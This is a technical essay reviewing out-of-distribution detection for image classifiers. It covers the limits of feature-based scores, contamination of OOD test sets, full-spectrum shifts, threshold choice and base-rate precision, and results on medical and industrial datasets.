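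A network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It labeled 95% of test images correctly, but its training had never required features that separate cats from dogs. Its penultimate-layer features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

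They then looked for the same problem in classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. One of their OOD datasets was ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes from the paper *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). They trained a linear classifier on the penultimate features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images. This "oracle" is not a usable detector, because it needs the OOD images in advance, but even it could not fully separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD. With the largest network they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect.

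Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary through feature space. KNN and the Mahalanobis distance draw curved boundaries, so they could in principle separate images that the oracle cannot.

Features that carry no information about the OOD images cause further errors. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a user can't make the right choice without knowing which OOD images will arrive. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel uninformative directions using ID data alone, helped on ResNets but hardly or not at all on transformers.

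Logit-based scores confuse uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which makes the correct label ambiguous. The logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, but this test may be unfair. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that those pictures often show zebras, an ImageNet-1K class, so high confidence is sometimes correct.

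A better estimate of the density of ID images would not necessarily help either. This matters for KNN, whose theoretical justification is that it estimates density. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

and the ID density is only one of the terms. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number in place of an image. ID values follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking values by their true ID density gives an AUROC of about 86%, because −2 looks as suspicious as 2 even though OOD values are almost never that low. Simply treating larger values as more OOD gives 92%, but only someone who knows where the OOD values lie would choose that rule.

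One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Replies to the argument

A detector can be useful without catching every OOD image. The argument shows that some OOD images will get past these scores, but how many has to be measured. The three-class network is an extreme case, since nothing in its training required it to distinguish one furry animal from another. A full CIFAR-10 classifier has to separate cats from dogs and deer from horses, which requires finer features. With that classifier, KNN has an AUROC of about 90% on CIFAR-100 images. Li and colleagues accept that existing scores sometimes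 do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

The argument's first step is also weaker than it looks, because a network's earlier layers can retain information that its training did not reward. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as ID, their multi-layer method PRISM had a mean AUROC of 86.62%, compared with 80.87% for KNN. That mean covers both easy and hard OOD datasets, so it is weak evidence about performance on near-OOD images alone.

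Some users also care more about wrong labels than about new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* distinguishes new-class detection from failure detection, which aims to reject images that the classifier would mislabel. For failure detection, it makes sense to measure uncertainty about the label, which MSP does directly.

These replies justify using a detector on images like those in the benchmark, but give less support for using it on other inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a new detector, acknowledges that it is unclear how well results on specific datasets indicate a general ability to detect OOD inputs, because most plausible inputs remain untested.

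A good average score can hide failures on particular classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked by hand that no image shows an ImageNet-1K class. The best detector overall combined a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

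In a test on plain black, white and grey images, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every image as in-distribution, while MSP accepted none. Both detectors used a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K. A detector with a good AUROC on photographs may therefore still fail to notice a covered lens or a broken camera.

### Known classes in the OOD test sets

A low score can be misleading too, if the supposedly OOD images contain known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. The table gives the share that showed an ImageNet-1K class, leaving out images they found unclear:

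| Dataset | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | not used for ImageNet | 59.5% |
| Species | not used | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | near-OOD | 41.6% |
| Textures | far-OOD | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far-OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | far-OOD | 2.5% |

As with Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR, some of this contamination comes from whole classes and some from single images. For example, the "hayfield" class in Places overlaps with "hay" in ImageNet, and a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate.

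A simple calculation shows how much contamination can matter. Suppose a share $c$ of the OOD test images show known classes, and the detector ranks them like ordinary ID images. The measured AUROC is then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A_{\text{clean}} + c \cdot 50\%$$

With known objects found in 41.6% of SSB-hard images, a detector that made no mistakes on the clean images and performed at chance on the rest would score only 79.2%. Averaged with a perfect score on NINCO, its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K would be 89.6%. ASH's 78.17%, the best result among the post-hoc scores with standard training, is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it appears. A detector could exceed that maximum by flagging known objects in the background as out-of-distribution, but the increase would come from mistakes.

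Contaminated images can lower the scores of stronger detectors more than those of weaker ones. If every detector treated these images like ordinary ID images, the gaps between detectors would shrink but their order would stay the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, a known class, and confidently accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and got credit for rejecting the image. After they removed the contaminated images from Species, the transformer's error rate fell by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage.

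OpenOOD's CIFAR test sets are probably much cleaner after the hand search of Tiny ImageNet and Places365, although Places365 may still contain some CIFAR-100 classes. CIFAR also has far fewer classes than ImageNet-1K, and a 32 × 32 image has little room for recognisable background objects.

Some OOD images could still show known classes, since the benchmark removes nothing from Textures, where a striped surface might belong to a tiger, a CIFAR-100 class. If 5% of an OOD dataset showed known classes, an AUROC of 92.1% on the other images would drop to 90.0% on the full dataset. This 2.1-point drop is nearly as large as KNN's lead over MSP on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, but the contamination would lower both methods' scores by similar amounts.

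### An audit for leaked training classes

Contamination can also occur in the data used to set up the detector. If those data include a class that the benchmark labels OOD, the detector will correctly score that class as familiar, and the benchmark will count this as an error. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a leak in a test on scanned documents, where one detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The class labeled OOD was memos, but the data used to train the network and set up the detector included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from those data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

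Balachandran's test for leaked classes has two conditions. A linear classifier given labels for which images are OOD must separate them from ID images with an AUROC of at least 95%, and the Mahalanobis distance and KNN must both score below 65%. A leaked class should meet both conditions because the network has learned to separate it from the other classes and it lies within the data that the detectors treat as normal. In 52 cases built to validate the test, it flagged 18 of the 20 leaks and one of the 32 clean cases.

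For the audit, Balachandran fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. He paired each of the four resulting classifiers with six OOD datasets, giving 24 ID–OOD pairs. The test flagged only the ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. On this pair, the linear classifier reached 95.3% and the better of the two detectors reached 63.5%, each within 2 points of its cut-off. The test did not flag the transformer on the same two datasets.

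Balachandran attributes the flag to real difficulty, because the many specific classes of CIFAR-100 cover much the same subject matter as the broad classes of CIFAR-10. This explanation is convincing because the two datasets share no classes and the detectors were trained only on CIFAR-100 images. The flagged pair also supports part of Li and colleagues' argument. The features contained nearly all the information needed to separate the two datasets, but the detectors could not extract it without examples of OOD images.

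The audit found no leaks, which is reassuring but not surprising, because standard benchmarks take their OOD images from a different dataset. The audit also omits Tiny ImageNet and Places365, the two OpenOOD sets with the most known overlap, and it can't detect known classes among the test images. STL-10, one of the six OOD datasets, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images are ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier by OpenOOD's definition. The test did not flag it, because the better detector on each network still separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 77% or 80%.

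### Familiar classes that look different

The STL-10 result suggests that detectors can respond to a change of source even when the classes stay the same. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a setting that counts this as an error. The detector must flag new classes but accept known classes under covariate shift, such as blur or a change of style.

Zhang and colleagues built full-spectrum versions of their ImageNet benchmarks, but not of their CIFAR benchmarks. They kept the same OOD images and added three kinds of shifted images to the ID test set. For ImageNet-1K, these were 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R's 30,000 images of known classes in other styles, and all of ImageNet-V2, a newer sample of photographs of the same classes.

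Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points for most methods. MSP dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, dropped the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

MSP does even worse on the shifted images alone. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so the original 45,000 test images make up about 47% of the enlarged ID set. The AUROC for those original images is still 76.02%, so the average AUROC for the shifted images must be about 47%. This means MSP scores a shifted image of a known class lower than a near-OOD image slightly more than half the time.

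Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog, and that a system that discards flagged images would lose labels that may be correct. Li and colleagues add that engineers design networks to give the same output when an image changes in unimportant ways, so it makes little sense to use those outputs to detect such changes.

Training for a better OOD score can also make the classifier less accurate on shifted images. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using TIN-597 images as the outliers, accuracy on shifted images fell by more than 10%.

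Other researchers want shifted images flagged. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be essential in medicine. Hospitals often have little training data, so a classifier may not work on images from a different scanner. A warning may then be more useful than trying to make the classifier generalise. Gutbrod and colleagues want benchmarks to measure separately how well a detector distinguishes ordinary ID images from shifted ones.

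Failure detection offers a compromise, in which a detector should accept a shifted image if the classifier labels it correctly and may reject it otherwise. By this standard, many of MSP's supposed false alarms in the full-spectrum results are useful warnings, because the classifier mislabels most of the shifted images. Its accuracy drops from 76.18% on the original ImageNet test images to 54.35% on the enlarged set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. The same alarms would be a nuisance if the classifier handled blur and changes of style well.

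### Thresholds and false alarms

A deployed detector needs a threshold, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress, and the user usually has to choose that threshold without OOD images. A practical method is to pick the threshold that flags a fixed share of ID validation images, such as 5%. With 1,000 validation images, the standard error of that share is about 0.7 percentage points. The user then knows roughly how many false alarms to expect, if the ID images in deployment resemble the validation images. The share of OOD images missed remains unknown because it depends on which OOD images the detector receives.

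The FPR@95 in OpenOOD v1.5, which takes its threshold from the OOD test images, can still illustrate what a good benchmark result means in use. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, KNN flags 34% of ID images at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, the best result of the four main scores. If 1% of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, the outcome is:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 95 | 5 | 100 |
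| ID images | 3,366 | 6,534 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 3,461 alarms are right, or 2.7%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images is OOD, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of OOD images caught and FPR the share of ID images flagged. MSP, which flags 48% of ID images, would have a precision of 2.0%. For half the alarms to be right at this base rate, a detector that catches 95% of OOD images could flag no more than about 1% of ID images. AUROC, which ignores the base rate, gives no hint of this.

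Some of the false alarms would still be useful, since the classifier misclassifies about 5% of ID images. But even if the detector flagged all of these misclassified images, only 17% of its alarms would be for OOD or misclassified images.

The detector still reduces the share of OOD images among accepted images from 1% to 0.08%. That reduction may justify checking a third of all images by hand if one missed OOD image could cause serious harm, but the checking would be hard to justify in a system that sorts holiday photographs.

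### Medical images

The error rates in this example apply only to CIFAR images, and detectors can behave very differently on other kinds. Gutbrod and colleagues extended OpenOOD's code to medical images and tested 24 post-hoc methods on three tasks. MIDOG involves recognising dividing cells in tissue samples, PhaKIR involves identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and OASIS-3 involves distinguishing brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. Near-OOD images include other types of cancer, unfamiliar instruments and brains with tumours. The AUROCs on near-OOD are:

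| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| ODIN | 61.37 | 41.78 | 59.53 | 54.23 |
| MSP | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |

KNN has the highest AUROC of the four scores on all three tasks, as it does on CIFAR-10, but that does not make it good enough to use. Its average depends heavily on the brain scans. On MIDOG it is level with ODIN, and on PhaKIR it is only 5 points above chance. On PhaKIR's far-OOD images, which show polyps and eye surgery, its AUROC is 37.75%, while ODIN's is 71.82%.

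The poor results for MSP on PhaKIR fit the argument by Li and colleagues. The classifier's mean confidence was 79% when it labeled ID images as graspers, a type of surgical gripping tool, but 94% when it gave that label to images of unfamiliar robotic instruments. In feature space, the unfamiliar instruments lay mostly near the graspers.

The number of classes may also matter. OASIS-3 has only two, so MSP, temperature scaling and GEN all depend entirely on the gap between the two logits, and all three have exactly the same AUROC on this dataset.

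Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that findings from natural images don't carry over to medical ones. They compare against ImageNet-1K, where logit-based scores tend to do better than feature-based ones, while on medical images they tend to do worse. The CIFAR-10 ranking transfers somewhat better, at least in putting KNN first, but it fails for some close competitors. RMDS easily beats plain MDS on CIFAR-100, but averages only 63.88% on medical near-OOD, compared with 78.61% for MDS.

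MDSEns shows the largest reversal, scoring worse than chance on CIFAR-100 near-OOD but achieving the best medical average, 96.14%. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the medical result may be misleading, because MDSEns uses early layers that respond strongly to differences in equipment and staining. It separated MIDOG images almost perfectly when both the cell type and the scanner changed, but did much worse when only the cell type changed. It also benefited from learning its layer weights on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images.

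Krumpl and colleagues also tested KNN, MSP and Energy on industrial images, with tasks such as inspecting almonds and wheat. KNN again had the highest average AUROC, at 92.47%, followed by MSP at 73.06% and Energy at 67.26%. But on one of the four tasks, which involves food-grade products, Energy was highest at 94.09%, followed by MSP at 90.61% and KNN at 89.87%.
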